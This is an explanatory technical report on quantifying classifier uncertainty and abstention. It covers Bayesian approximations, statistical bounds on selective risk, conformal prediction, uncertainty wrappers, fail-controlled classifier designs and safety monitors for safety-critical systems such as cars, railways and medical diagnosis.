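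Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from depending too much on any of them. If developers leave dropout on after training and run the same input many times, the answers vary, and developers can treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. However, the spread depends partly on the share of the network they switch off, and if that share is fixed, the spread does not necessarily shrink as the training data grow.

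The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. Where the fit hardly changes, the data constrain the weights only weakly, so the method lets them vary widely. It then averages predictions over a bell-shaped distribution of weights around the trained values. Developers often apply it only to the last layer to reduce computation. The method ignores very different networks that might fit equally well.

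In 2025 and 2026, these methods remain approximations whose accuracy is hard to check, because researchers have compared them with long MCMC runs only on networks far smaller than those in commercial use. Computing requirements still limit the use of ensembles, since five networks take about five times as much computing to train and run as one. For very large models, researchers often apply Bayesian methods only to the last layer or to a small set of added weights. Adoption is also uneven. In air traffic research, most deep-learning models that predicted aircraft paths in busy airspace in 2025 still gave a single forecast with no measure of uncertainty, and the Bayesian alternatives were still research proposals.

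## The case for a statistical bound on the errors that get through

If labelled cases are available, counting how often a classifier's confident answers are wrong is much easier than checking whether an approximate Bayesian average over neural networks is close to the true one. Some statisticians and computer scientists therefore argue that a confidence score needs no theory behind it. The score can come from a Bayesian average, a single network or a rule of thumb, as long as someone measures on fresh labelled cases how often the answers scoring above a threshold are wrong.

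In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this view to modern image classifiers. They also objected that the costs in Chow's rule are hard to set, as in a self-driving system that hands control back to its driver. In their method, the user sets an acceptable error rate instead.

### The guarantee

The user chooses two numbers. The first, α, is the highest acceptable selective risk. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance that the method fails to deliver it. The method then uses a sample of labelled cases to choose a threshold such that

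P(selective risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random draw of the labelled sample. Suppose 100 hospitals each draw a sample from the same population and set a threshold with α = 5% and δ = 0.1. On average, at least 90 of them will have a true selective risk of 5% or less. The others will have drawn samples that make the classifier look better than it is, and they cannot tell this from their own data.

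The guarantee holds for any classifier, score and sample size, provided the labelled cases are independent, were not used in training, and come from the same population as the cases the classifier will be used on. If the populations differ, the guarantee can fail, as Zhou and Wang (2026) found in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* when they tested on groups missing from the labelled sample.

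### Setting the threshold

Zhou and Wang give a simple version of the method:

1. Run the classifier on n labelled cases and sort them by confidence score.
2. Treat each score as a candidate threshold. Count the k cases that score at least that high, and the x errors among them.
3. From k and x, calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate, allowing a chance of only δ′ = δ/n that the limit is too low.
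4. Keep the lowest threshold whose limit is no higher than α. If none passes, always abstain.

The lowest passing threshold gives the highest coverage. Dividing δ by n corrects for having tried many thresholds. Each of the n limits has at most a δ/n chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. The guarantee therefore holds even if the developer picks whichever threshold looks best.

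Developers often skip the confidence limit and lower the threshold until the observed error rate reaches the target. This favours thresholds whose observed error rate is low by chance. In simulations with 200 labelled cases and a target of 5%, Zhou and Wang found that the true error rate of such thresholds exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials.

### Two ways to calculate the limit

The exact binomial limit, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the error rate b that solves

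Σ_{j=0}^{x} C(k, j) b^j (1 − b)^{k−j} = δ′

The left side is the probability of seeing x or fewer errors in k answers if the true error rate is b. For any rate above the solution, the probability of so few errors is below δ′.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler limit:

x/k + √(ln(1/δ′) / (2k))

The second term is a safety margin that depends only on the number of answers and δ′. It allows for as much random variation as an error rate of 50% would produce. Counts of rare errors vary much less, and the exact limit accounts for this.

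The table applies both limits to the made-up classifier from the first section, with 1,000 labelled cases and δ = 0.1, so that δ′ = 0.0001.

| | Always answers | Moderate threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Errors | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Observed selective risk | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Exact upper limit | 6.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Hoeffding's upper limit | 10.7% | 8.2% | 8.4% |

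With the exact limit, the moderate threshold, where the classifier's observed error rate is 1.0%, passes for a target of 3%. With Hoeffding's limit, none of the three thresholds passes even for a target of 8%. Hoeffding's limit is also higher at the high threshold than at the moderate one, because having fewer answers to count raises the limit more than having fewer errors lowers it.

The choice of limit can decide whether a classifier is usable. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, with 200 labelled cases and a target of 10%, the classifier could answer 54.5% of cases on average with the exact limit and none with Hoeffding's. A normal approximation, the margin-of-error formula many people learn as standard, is unsafe here because its margin is zero when there are no errors, so a single correct answer would appear to prove the classifier perfect. *SIFT* (2026), which uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's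 guarantee to check the written reasoning of language models, warns that a normal approximation supports only a claim about very large samples.

### How many clean answers a target needs

The best possible result is no errors at all. With x = 0, the equation for the exact limit becomes (1 − b)^k = δ′, so the threshold passes if

k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − α))

With 200 labelled cases and δ = 0.1, δ′ is 0.0005 and ln(1/δ′) is about 7.6. Certifying a 10% target then requires 73 error-free answers, and certifying a 5% target requires 149. Hoeffding's limit would require about 380 answers for the 10% target and 1,520 for the 5% target. Both exceed the 200 cases available, so it could not certify either target even for a perfect classifier.

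For a target of 0.1%, the formula gives 7,598 error-free answers, or about 3.8 million with Hoeffding's limit. But 7,598 is too low, because each labelled case adds a candidate threshold to correct for, and the developer now needs far more than 200 cases. With δ = 0.1/n, a classifier that answers everything needs about 11,700 labelled cases without an error. If it abstains on 30% of them, it needs about 17,200 in total.

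At δ′ = 0.0005, a single error raises the number of answers required from 7,598 to about 10,000. A target of 0.01%, which matches ONR's limit for a single computer-based system, would require about 142,000 labelled cases with no errors or abstentions.

Much of this requirement comes from the correction for trying many thresholds. A developer who fixed a single threshold in advance could use δ′ = 0.1 and would need only 2,302 error-free answers for the 0.1% target.

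### Guaranteed risk for neural networks

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the correction by testing fewer thresholds. Their algorithm starts near the middle of the sorted cases. If the limit there is below the target, it tries a more permissive threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range. With 5,000 labelled cases it tries 13 thresholds, so they divide δ by 13 instead of 5,000.

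The algorithm uses the labels to decide which threshold to try next, but the proof assumes that each threshold was chosen without them. Correcting for every candidate threshold, as Zhou and Wang do, avoids this problem but gives a stricter limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on standard collections of photographs with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, their network was right on about 93.5% of images when it always answered. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they report a guaranteed error rate of 2% with almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. When only the first guess counted, the network could answer just 26% of images for the same target.

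They also compared two confidence scores. One was the network's highest class probability, and the other was the variation under Monte Carlo dropout, the approximate Bayesian method from the previous section. The two did about equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the class probability and more than 20% with dropout. The comparison covers one network and one way of using dropout, but it supports the argument for judging scores by their results.

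The guarantee holds even for a useless score, but the classifier can then end up answering few or no cases. If a score ranks errors no lower than correct answers, the selective risk is the same at every threshold, so a target below that risk forces the classifier to abstain on everything. Zhou and Wang tested detectors that listened for faulty machines. The detectors' scores were only slightly better than chance at separating errors from correct answers, and for targets up to 20% the certified thresholds left almost no answers. Better scores, Bayesian or otherwise, are still valuable because they let the classifier answer more cases for the same target.

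### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treated threshold-setting as hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, they test the hypothesis that its risk is above α. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α. If the p-value is small enough, the threshold passes. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the same test as comparing the exact binomial limit with α.

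Existing methods for testing many hypotheses at once apply under the new framing. One of these, fixed-sequence testing, tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. The developer lists the thresholds before looking at the labelled cases, usually from strictest to most permissive, then tests them in order and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

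The table gives the number of error-free answers needed with δ = 0.1.

| Target α | Hoeffding, 200 candidates | Exact limit, 200 candidates | Exact limit, fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 380 | 73 | 22 |
| 5% | about 1,520 | 149 | 45 |
| 0.1% | about 3.8 million | 7,598 | 2,302 |

In fixed-sequence testing, a very strict threshold leaves too few answers to pass even if all of them are right, and one failure ends the search. The list of thresholds must therefore start at one that lets enough cases through. In an ImageNet test with a target error rate of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. For a target of 0.1%, the first threshold would need at least 2,302 answers.

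Learn-then-Test can also control several risks together by requiring a threshold to pass a separate test for each one. Geifman and El-Yaniv counted all errors equally and left separate control of false positives and false negatives to later work. With Learn-then-Test, a hospital could require, for example, that at most 5% of "tumour" answers and 0.5% of "no tumour" answers be wrong. It would need enough labelled cases that received each answer, and the stricter target would again account for most of the cases needed.

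### Why a set of labels is a different guarantee

Conformal prediction, an older method with roots in 1940s statistics, also uses labelled cases to provide a guarantee for any classifier. It returns a set of classes that probably includes the right one, so an uncertain scan might get the set "tumour or no tumour".

In a common version, the developer scores each labelled case by subtracting the probability of its true class from 1. With 999 cases and a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 950th smallest score. For a new case, the set includes every class whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. The set then has a 95% to 95.1% chance of containing the true class. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a statistics blog, calls it unintuitive that the method has no formal requirements for the score.

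A safety-critical system usually needs one answer. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) explains the usual conversion, in which the system answers if the prediction set contains exactly one class and abstains otherwise. An answer can be wrong only if the set missed the true class, so the chance of a confident error is at most 5%.

That 5% is a share of all cases, so in 1,000 cases it allows about 50 confident errors, whether the classifier answers 900 cases or 100. The selective risk would be under 6% with 900 answers and 50% with 100. The overall rate is never higher than the selective risk, so a bound on selective risk also bounds the overall rate, but the reverse does not hold.

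An engineer estimating failures per demand needs a bound on the overall error rate, but a doctor who has just received an answer needs a bound on the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the classifier answered. The classifier's abstentions on other cases do not make this answer any safer.

The two guarantees also differ in how they account for the choice of labelled sample. Conformal prediction's 95% is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so the cutoff from one particular sample may do worse. Learn-then-Test limits the chance of drawing such a sample. Conformal prediction's guarantee is weaker but needs less data. With a target of 0.1%, it can start to exclude classes with 999 labelled cases, whereas even the least demanding test above needs 2,302 error-free answers. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*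 (2023) examines whether conformal prediction's guarantees can be strong enough for safety-critical uses.

### A separate bound for each type of situation

A single bound for the whole population can hide a dangerously high error rate in one group, such as the patients with metal implants in the first section's example. At 99.9% confidence, the exact upper limit on the error rate for all 10,000 scans is about 2.5%. Calculated separately, the limit is about 0.8% for the ordinary scans and about 37% for the implant scans.

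Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed uncertainty wrappers to make this kind of separation. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the idea, using traffic-sign recognition as their example. A wrapper estimates how likely a classifier's answer is to be wrong without examining its internal workings. It uses information about the situation, including information the classifier never receives. For example, a rain sensor might show that the camera's view is poor, and GPS might show that the car has left the country whose signs the classifier was trained on.

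The wrapper sorts situations with a decision tree, in which each path ends in a leaf such as "heavy rain, dirty lens, distant sign". The developer counts the classifier's errors in each leaf and calculates an upper limit on the error rate there. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), the cases for this step must represent the intended use and be separate from those used to build the tree. A separate check estimates the chance that the car is outside the intended area of use.

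The limit on the error rate can therefore differ widely for the same answer. In an example from Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, the classifier detects a 50 km/h sign in three situations, with limits of 0.2%, 1.7% and 100%. A limit of 100% guarantees nothing, so the car should ignore the answer. Situation-specific limits are useful in practice because, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*, a system that has them does not always have to behave as if it were in the worst case.

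In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested a version for sequences of images. They used 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign, and added realistic rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. The classifier got 7.9% of single images wrong. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

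Their wrapper also used the results from earlier images, such as how many agreed with the current vote. They required at least 200 labelled images in each leaf and set each limit at 99.9% confidence. For 65.9% of the test cases, the limit on the error rate was 0.72%, the lowest the wrapper gave. This was less than half the limit from a wrapper that used only the current image, and it applied to almost twice as many cases.

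At 99.9% confidence, a leaf with only 200 images would have a limit of 3.4% even if it had no errors. Reaching 0.72% takes about 960 error-free images. Every extra split in the tree leaves fewer cases in each leaf, so distinguishing situations more finely loosens the limits.

The 99.9% confidence also applies to each leaf separately. A tree of the depth they allowed can have up to 256 leaves, and with that many leaves the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 23%. A more serious problem is that the labelled images came from only 392 series, each reused under 28 sets of conditions. Images of the same sign tend to produce the same mistakes, so they contain less information than the same number of independent images, and the true confidence is probably lower than 99.9%.

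Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*. Their classifiers identified types of white blood cell from laser measurements, and their limits were based on 2.3 million cells from just 33 blood samples. The wrapper converted these limits into a range for the share of each cell type in a new sample. Most ranges included the true share, but a few were too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suspect this was because cells from the same sample are not independent, and say that avoiding this dependence would take an unrealistic number of blood samples.

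Wrappers also depend on developers thinking of the right factors. A tree with no information about implants cannot put implant patients in their own leaf. *CUBICS* (2026) also assesses a component situation by situation, and it updates its estimates with evidence from operation. This could correct a wrong estimate for a situation the developers had defined.

### Passing the test by never answering

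A classifier that always abstains makes no confident errors, so it meets any limit on them. In a trial on computer security alerts, Li found that one classifier met its error target without labelling any alerts, although this did not happen again when Li retrained it.

A bound on selective risk gives some protection against excessive abstention, because the classifier must answer enough cases for a threshold to pass. With 200 labelled cases and a target of 10%, it must answer at least 73, just over a third of the sample. This protection disappears in large samples. With a million labelled cases, 153 error-free answers are enough, so the classifier could abstain on 99.98% of cases.

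Published error rates at very low coverage are also unreliable because they come from few answers, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out. By the paper's formula, an error rate observed on 50 answers could be up to 19 percentage points from the true rate at 95% confidence.

The direct remedy is to require a minimum coverage as well. Li combines a limit α on confident errors across all cases with a minimum coverage ρ. Together they limit the selective risk to α/ρ and guarantee that at least ρ − α of all cases get a correct answer. With α = 5% and ρ = 50%, at most 10% of the answers are wrong and at least 45% of all cases are answered correctly. The limit on errors is the weaker guarantee because it comes from conformal prediction and holds only on average over possible samples, while the minimum coverage holds with a stated confidence for the threshold actually in use.

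Some classifiers cannot reach the minimum coverage, ρ, at any cutoff. Suppose a conformal classifier gives a scan's two classes probabilities of 80% and 20%. With a cutoff below 0.2 the prediction set is empty, from 0.2 up to 0.8 it contains one class, and from 0.8 it contains both. The classifier answers only when the set contains one class, and the range of cutoffs where this happens differs from scan to scan. From these ranges, the developer can calculate the largest share of cases the classifier could answer with any single cutoff, without labels. If that share is below ρ, no cutoff will reach the minimum coverage.

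Li warns that a program can also pass by using broader classes. A program that often confuses two kinds of attack will make fewer errors if it only has to report "attack", but the user will get less information. A safety case should therefore fix the classes as well as the minimum coverage before the test.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, jointly guarantee a selective risk of at most α, a minimum coverage, and a minimum net benefit after subtracting a penalty for abstentions. Their algorithm tests a list of settings fixed beforehand and chooses the one with the highest guaranteed benefit among those that meet both the risk and coverage requirements. If none meets both, it returns "INFEASIBLE", so a developer cannot mistake a classifier that never answers for a success.

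The combined guarantee needs more data. The labelled sample must contain at least 32 ln(32m/δ)/π cases, where m is the number of settings and π the minimum coverage. With 35 settings and δ = 0.1, this is about 600 cases for a minimum coverage of 50% and 3,000 for 10%. Strict error targets require far more cases. For a classifier that answers everything without error, the guarantee requires about 23,400 cases to certify a selective risk of 0.1%, whereas the exact binomial limit would require about 5,900 with the same 35 settings. Its formula is looser than the binomial limit partly because it also handles graded losses, such as the share of pixels that a program labels wrongly.

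In their experiments, the method's advantage depended on the task. On one collection of photographs, in which the program labelled every pixel, it certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality, but on another the Hoeffding method did better. The guarantee of net benefit also requires the user to set a value for an answer and a penalty for an abstention, the figures that Geifman and El-Yaniv had wanted to avoid.

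## The case for designing the system so that a refusal is safe

The consequences of an abstention depend on how the rest of the system responds. Dependability engineers, who study how systems stay safe when their parts fail, believe that good design can make these consequences less serious. They expect every classifier to make mistakes, so they try to replace wrong answers with abstentions and build the rest of the system to cope without an answer.

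A group at the University of Florence has developed this approach for classifiers in a series of papers. One member, Bondavalli (2024), advised researchers to work on mechanisms that control how a classifier fails instead of pursuing perfect accuracy.

### Wrong outputs and missing outputs

A classifier's confident error is a content failure (a wrong output), and its abstention is an omission failure (no output). Omissions are usually easier to handle because the rest of the system can detect that an expected output is missing, whereas a wrong class looks just like a right one.

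*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) explains that railway components exchange messages in regular cycles. If a component stays silent for many cycles in a row, the system treats it as faulty and moves to a safe state. A classifier that abstains repeatedly would trigger the same response.

Some systems cannot reach a safe state immediately. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* gives the example of a car's brakes, which have to keep working after a fault until the driver reaches a safe place. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and its crew have very little time to respond on final approach. If a classifier that checks the runway for obstacles abstains shortly before touchdown, the crew need another way to check the runway, or enough height to climb away and try again.

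A classifier that reads traffic signs from a moving car can abstain on several images without causing harm, provided it recognises the sign while there is still time to brake. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cite a traffic-light detector that found every red light in its test within 1.6 seconds, at a distance of at least 80 metres. A car at 50 km/h travels about 22 metres in that time.

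The response to an abstention can also be dangerous. If a pedestrian detector abstains and the car brakes hard, the car may avoid a pedestrian the detector would have missed. But if this happens often on a busy motorway, other cars may hit it from behind. Handing the decision to a human is also risky, especially if they have only seconds to react.

### What a safety wrapper does to the error rate

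A safety wrapper is a safety monitor that surrounds a classifier and blocks answers it suspects are wrong. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe its effect with simple arithmetic. Without a wrapper, the classifier has accuracy α and misclassification probability ε = 1 − α. The wrapper splits both between answers and abstentions:

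α = α_w + φ_c

ε = ε_w + φ_m

Here α_w is the share of all cases that still get a right answer, and ε_w is the share that still get a wrong one. The wrapper blocks the rest. It blocks a right answer in a share φ_c of all cases and a wrong answer in a share φ_m, so the total abstention rate is φ = φ_c + φ_m.

Khokhar and colleagues tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on records of network traffic that included attacks. Their results correspond to these numbers for every 1,000 records:

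| | Forest alone right | Forest alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 752 | 25 | 777 |
| Blocked | 125 | 98 | 223 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

The wrapper cuts confident errors from 123 to 25, removing 79% of them (φ_m/ε). Selective risk falls from 12.3% to 3.2%, and coverage falls from 100% to 77.7%. Only 44% of the wrapper's abstentions replaced an error (φ_m/φ).

The second ratio determines whether the wrapper is worth using. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of d, as in Chow's rule. The average loss is ε without the wrapper and ε_w + dφ with it, so the wrapper reduces the loss when

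d < φ_m/φ

In this example, the wrapper reduces the loss only if d, the harm of an abstention as a fraction of the harm of an error, is below 0.44. If the rest of the system handles abstentions well, d may be far below that. If an abstention is as harmful as an error, d is 1 and no wrapper can reduce the loss, because φ_m/φ is never above 1.

A wrapper of this kind can only block answers, so it cannot make a poor classifier good. An earlier paper from the group, *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024), reports tests of a neural network that got 40.8% of a set of photographs wrong. One wrapper reduced the confident errors to 13.9% of all cases, but the system then answered fewer than half of them, and 29% of its answers were still wrong.

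### Nine designs

Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier with such a mechanism a fail-controlled classifier. They describe nine designs, five of which add a check to a single classifier:

- A self-checking classifier calculates its own trust score while it works. The score might be the distance between the input and the boundary between classes.
- A watchdog timer measures how long the classifier takes. It blocks answers that come too early, and one that comes too late counts as missing anyway. The timer works with any classifier and needs almost no computing, but it catches few errors, and engineers have to retune it when the hardware changes.
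- An input processor looks for damage, tampering or unfamiliar features in the input. It can abstain without running the classifier at all. Some versions also clean up a noisy image and pass on the cleaned copy.
- An output processor usually applies an ordinary reject region to the highest class probability. Some versions instead abstain if the probabilities are too evenly spread.
- A safety wrapper combines evidence from the input, the output and, where engineers have access to it, the classifier's internal state.

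The other four designs combine several fail-controlled classifiers:

- Recovery blocks run them one after another. If the first abstains, the second tries, and the system abstains only if all of them do.
- Voting runs them in parallel and gives an answer if at least k of the n classifiers agree on it.
- Weighted voting counts some votes more heavily than others. Khokhar and colleagues used 1 − ε_w as the weight, so classifiers with fewer confident errors counted for more.
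- Stacking trains another classifier to make the final decision from the others' answers and trust scores.

The order of classifiers in a recovery block matters because the system uses the first answer it gets. If the first classifier rarely abstains, the others hardly ever run and the system outputs the first one's errors. Khokhar and colleagues therefore start with classifiers that make few confident errors, even if they abstain often, and end with those that abstain least.

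SPROUT, a safety wrapper from 2023, is an example of such a check. It calculates nine measures of uncertainty, such as the highest class probability and whether other classifiers give the same answer. A random forest then blocks or passes the answer based on these measures. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli trained this forest on more than 13 million answers from eight classifiers on 29 datasets, then tested it on four other datasets.

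In SPROUT's best result, a simple classifier misclassified 22.63% of network records, and the wrapper blocked 22.64% of the answers, including every wrong one. For a decision tree on other network data, the wrapper halved the errors but reduced the share of cases answered correctly from 85.2% to 80.2%. The blocking decision depended most on measures that compared the predictions of several classifiers. The main classifier's highest probability accounted for less than 3% of the total importance. Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues also report in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* that combining several rejection rules gives a good balance between accuracy, abstentions and cost.

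### How many errors the designs removed

Khokhar and colleagues tested seven of the nine designs. They left out the watchdog timer because its results depend on the hardware, and the self-checking classifier because widely used algorithms do not usually provide the scores it needs.

Three of their datasets were tables of measurements covering network attacks, software errors, and faults in a control system, such as air and oil leaks. In each, the classifier had to distinguish normal from abnormal operation. To simulate surprises, they removed some kinds of attack, error or leak from the training data. The removed kinds made up 20% of the test cases for the attacks, 8% for the software errors and 12% for the control system. The other three datasets were images of flowers, food and facial expressions, some of which they rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered.

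The table gives results for the random forest. The input processor uses a second tree-based classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs. The output processor abstains if the highest probability is below 80%, and the safety wrapper abstains if either check fails. Figures are percentages of all test cases, except the share of errors removed.

| Data | Design | Confident errors | Abstentions | Share of errors removed | Correct answers lost |
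|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | No check | 12.3 | 0 | – | – |
| | Input processor | 2.6 | 22.2 | 79 | 12.4 |
| | Output processor | 12.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| | Safety wrapper | 2.5 | 22.3 | 79 | 12.5 |
| Control system | No check | 12.6 | 0 | – | – |
| | Input processor | under 0.1 | 12.6 | 99.8 | 0.1 |
| | Output processor | 12.6 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Safety wrapper | under 0.1 | 12.6 | 99.8 | 0.1 |
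| Software errors | No check | 6.2 | 0 | – | – |
| | Input processor | 1.8 | 6.6 | 70 | 2.2 |
| | Output processor | 5.6 | 2.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| | Safety wrapper | 1.4 | 9.2 | 78 | 4.4 |

The input processor performed best on the control system, where nearly all the forest's errors involved the oil leak missing from its training data. The input processor blocked all of these cases and almost nothing else. It also blocked most of the unfamiliar network attacks, but the forest would have classified many of them correctly. A classifier can sometimes label an attack as abnormal even if its training data included no attacks of that kind.

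These results may overstate how well the input processor detects unfamiliar inputs. Its checker is a classifier trained on labelled examples, and some of those examples must be unfamiliar inputs. Khokhar and colleagues explain which cases they withheld from the main classifiers, but not which examples they used to train the checker. If the checker's examples resembled the withheld attacks or the oil leak, a truly unfamiliar input would be harder to detect than those test cases were.

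The table also understates how well the output processor can work. The forest nearly always reports a probability above 80%, so the check almost never blocks anything. With the same threshold, a logistic regression model abstained on 62% of the network records. In the 2024 study, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each classifier. The output processor then removed 68% of the forest's errors on the network data, while blocking correct answers in only 1.3% of all cases. On the control-system data, it still removed just 9% of errors. The forest gave high probabilities to its wrong answers about the unfamiliar leak, so a better threshold could do little.

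In the image tests, the best safety wrappers removed almost 90% of one network's errors in recognising facial expressions. In flower recognition, only about 30% to 40% of the abstentions replaced errors. Two of the results reported for an input processor are inconsistent. It rejected 83% to 99% of the altered images, which made up 20% of the test cases, so it should have abstained on at least 16% of all cases. Its reported average abstention rate is 3.2%.

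### Why the best design depends on the aim

Khokhar and colleagues recommend input processors for systems that can tolerate more abstentions, and recovery blocks where accuracy matters most. An input processor abstains when an input looks unfamiliar, even if the classifier might have classified it correctly. With recovery blocks, when one classifier abstains, the next one tries, so the system loses fewer correct answers.

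However, accuracy here means the share of all cases answered correctly, so accuracy and confident errors can rise together. One version of the recovery blocks ended with a plain decision tree that never abstained, so it answered every unfamiliar case on the three tables of measurements. Without that tree, the recovery blocks abstained on 48% to 98% of those cases.

Voting left the fewest confident errors overall, so it is a stronger candidate than either recommended design for systems in which abstentions are safe and errors are not. Only stacking increased the number of correct answers, and only when there were two classes. Its final classifier learned that when the other classifiers abstained, the case was often abnormal, so it classified those cases as abnormal. This improved accuracy, but as a result stacking never abstained on the unfamiliar cases in the tables.

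Khokhar (2026) reports in *Software Architectures for Trustworthy Classifiers* that the group's designs consistently removed a significant share of errors across a wide range of datasets and classifiers. The approach depends on a train, car or control room responding safely when the classifier abstains, but the 2024 and 2025 experiments end at the abstention and do not test that response.

### Errors that the classifiers share

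Combining classifiers works best when they make different mistakes. The double-fault measure is the share of all cases that both classifiers in a pair get wrong, or that every classifier in a larger set gets wrong. The same problem occurs in other equipment, where a backup is useless if it fails together with the part it backs up. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

Khokhar and colleagues report how often both classifiers in a pair were wrong on the same case (a double fault), averaged over the three tables of measurements. One pair was a random forest and XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, with the same type of checker on their inputs. They made confident errors on 2.7% and 2.6% of cases. If their errors had been independent within each table, both would have been wrong on about 0.1% of cases. The reported figure is 3%, which must be rounded up from at most 2.6%, because the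 two can't both be wrong more often than XGBoost is. The two classifiers therefore shared almost all of their errors.

Another pair of classifiers used different types of checker and had error rates of 1.6% and 2.7%. Both were wrong on a reported 1% of cases, which, even allowing for rounding, is at least eight times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The different checkers may have helped, but the two classifiers still shared a good part of their errors.

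A low double-fault figure for the whole set can be misleading for a majority vote, because the measure counts only the cases where every classifier is wrong. If three of five classifiers agree on a wrong answer and the other two are right, the vote is wrong but the measure doesn't count the error.

Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. Suppose that half of each sensor's errors occur on the same difficult 5% of cases, and that the remaining errors are independent. Each sensor is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is now wrong on about 5.1% of cases instead of 0.9%. Adding more sensors of the same kind could not bring this below 5%.

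### Adelard's safety monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues prepared a set of safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of which covers a machine-learning sensor that recognises objects and a safety monitor that checks it. It is hard to show that a learned sensor is reliable enough by itself, so the template relies more on a simpler component that engineers can check by established methods. Nuclear plants have long used separate protection systems in this way, and a 2026 nuclear report discusses monitors for machine learning.

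The template includes a claim about each part of the system. The sensor must perform as required, the monitor's guards must detect when the system is leaving its safe operating region, and a recovery action must bring it back. Engineers must also justify a claim that the three parts combined are safe enough, which includes accounting for the chance that the sensor and the monitor fail together.

The monitor can contain several kinds of guard. An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the sensor. For example, a photocell can detect when it is too dark to fly a drone. A behaviour guard checks outputs against known limits, such as a maximum speed for the current weather. A health guard checks for signs that the learned model is unreliable, for example by making small changes to the most influential parts of an input and counting how often the predicted class stays the same.

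No single guard is enough. A health guard that slightly changes the image and checks whether the predicted class changes can miss an unfamiliar object, because the model may give it the same wrong class each time. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore say that this guard should work alongside others. They also doubt that a confidence score calculated as part of the model's prediction is different enough from the model to serve as the only check.

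When a guard detects a problem, the vehicle might slow down, correct its course, pause in a safe state or return to its starting point. Bloomfield and colleagues use conventional software for these actions so that engineers can verify them with conventional methods. They also recommend keeping machine learning out of the guards.

A monitor is feasible only if engineers can define an operating region that is safe but still large enough for the vehicle to do its job. The region must also be simpler to describe than the classifier's task, and the monitor must detect a departure early enough for the recovery to work. The monitor will not detect errors that stay within the region. For example, if a small change in an image makes the sensor switch from one plausible object to another, both outputs may be within the limits.

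The template also lists reasons why the argument might fail, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. A guard may take too long, or interrupt so often that it makes the vehicle less safe. The sensor and the guard may also depend on the same data or perform poorly in the same conditions. Engineers can reduce this dependence by using different input data or separate computers, or they can allow for it when they calculate confidence.

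Even a useful guard may bring only a modest improvement. In one of the template's illustrative claims, a guard that checks the car's GPS position removes 80% of false traffic-light detections. That would reduce a false-detection rate of one in 100 to one in 500, which is still 20 times the lowest failure rate that ONR accepts for a single computer-based system.

### When the monitor has learned from the same data

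One objection is that a monitor trained on the same data as the classifier will fail on many of the same inputs. The double-fault results support this objection, because even different types of classifier shared many errors. Serban goes further, arguing that only neural networks perform well enough at object recognition and that they all have the same weaknesses. If so, a second neural network would be a poor backup for the first.

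However, a monitor doesn't have to repeat the classifier's task. Serban suggests that a drone flying at high altitude could use its altimeter to reject a camera's report of a bird. The altimeter did not learn from the camera's training images, so gaps in those images cannot affect it. A shared cause, such as a power failure, can still stop both the camera and the altimeter.

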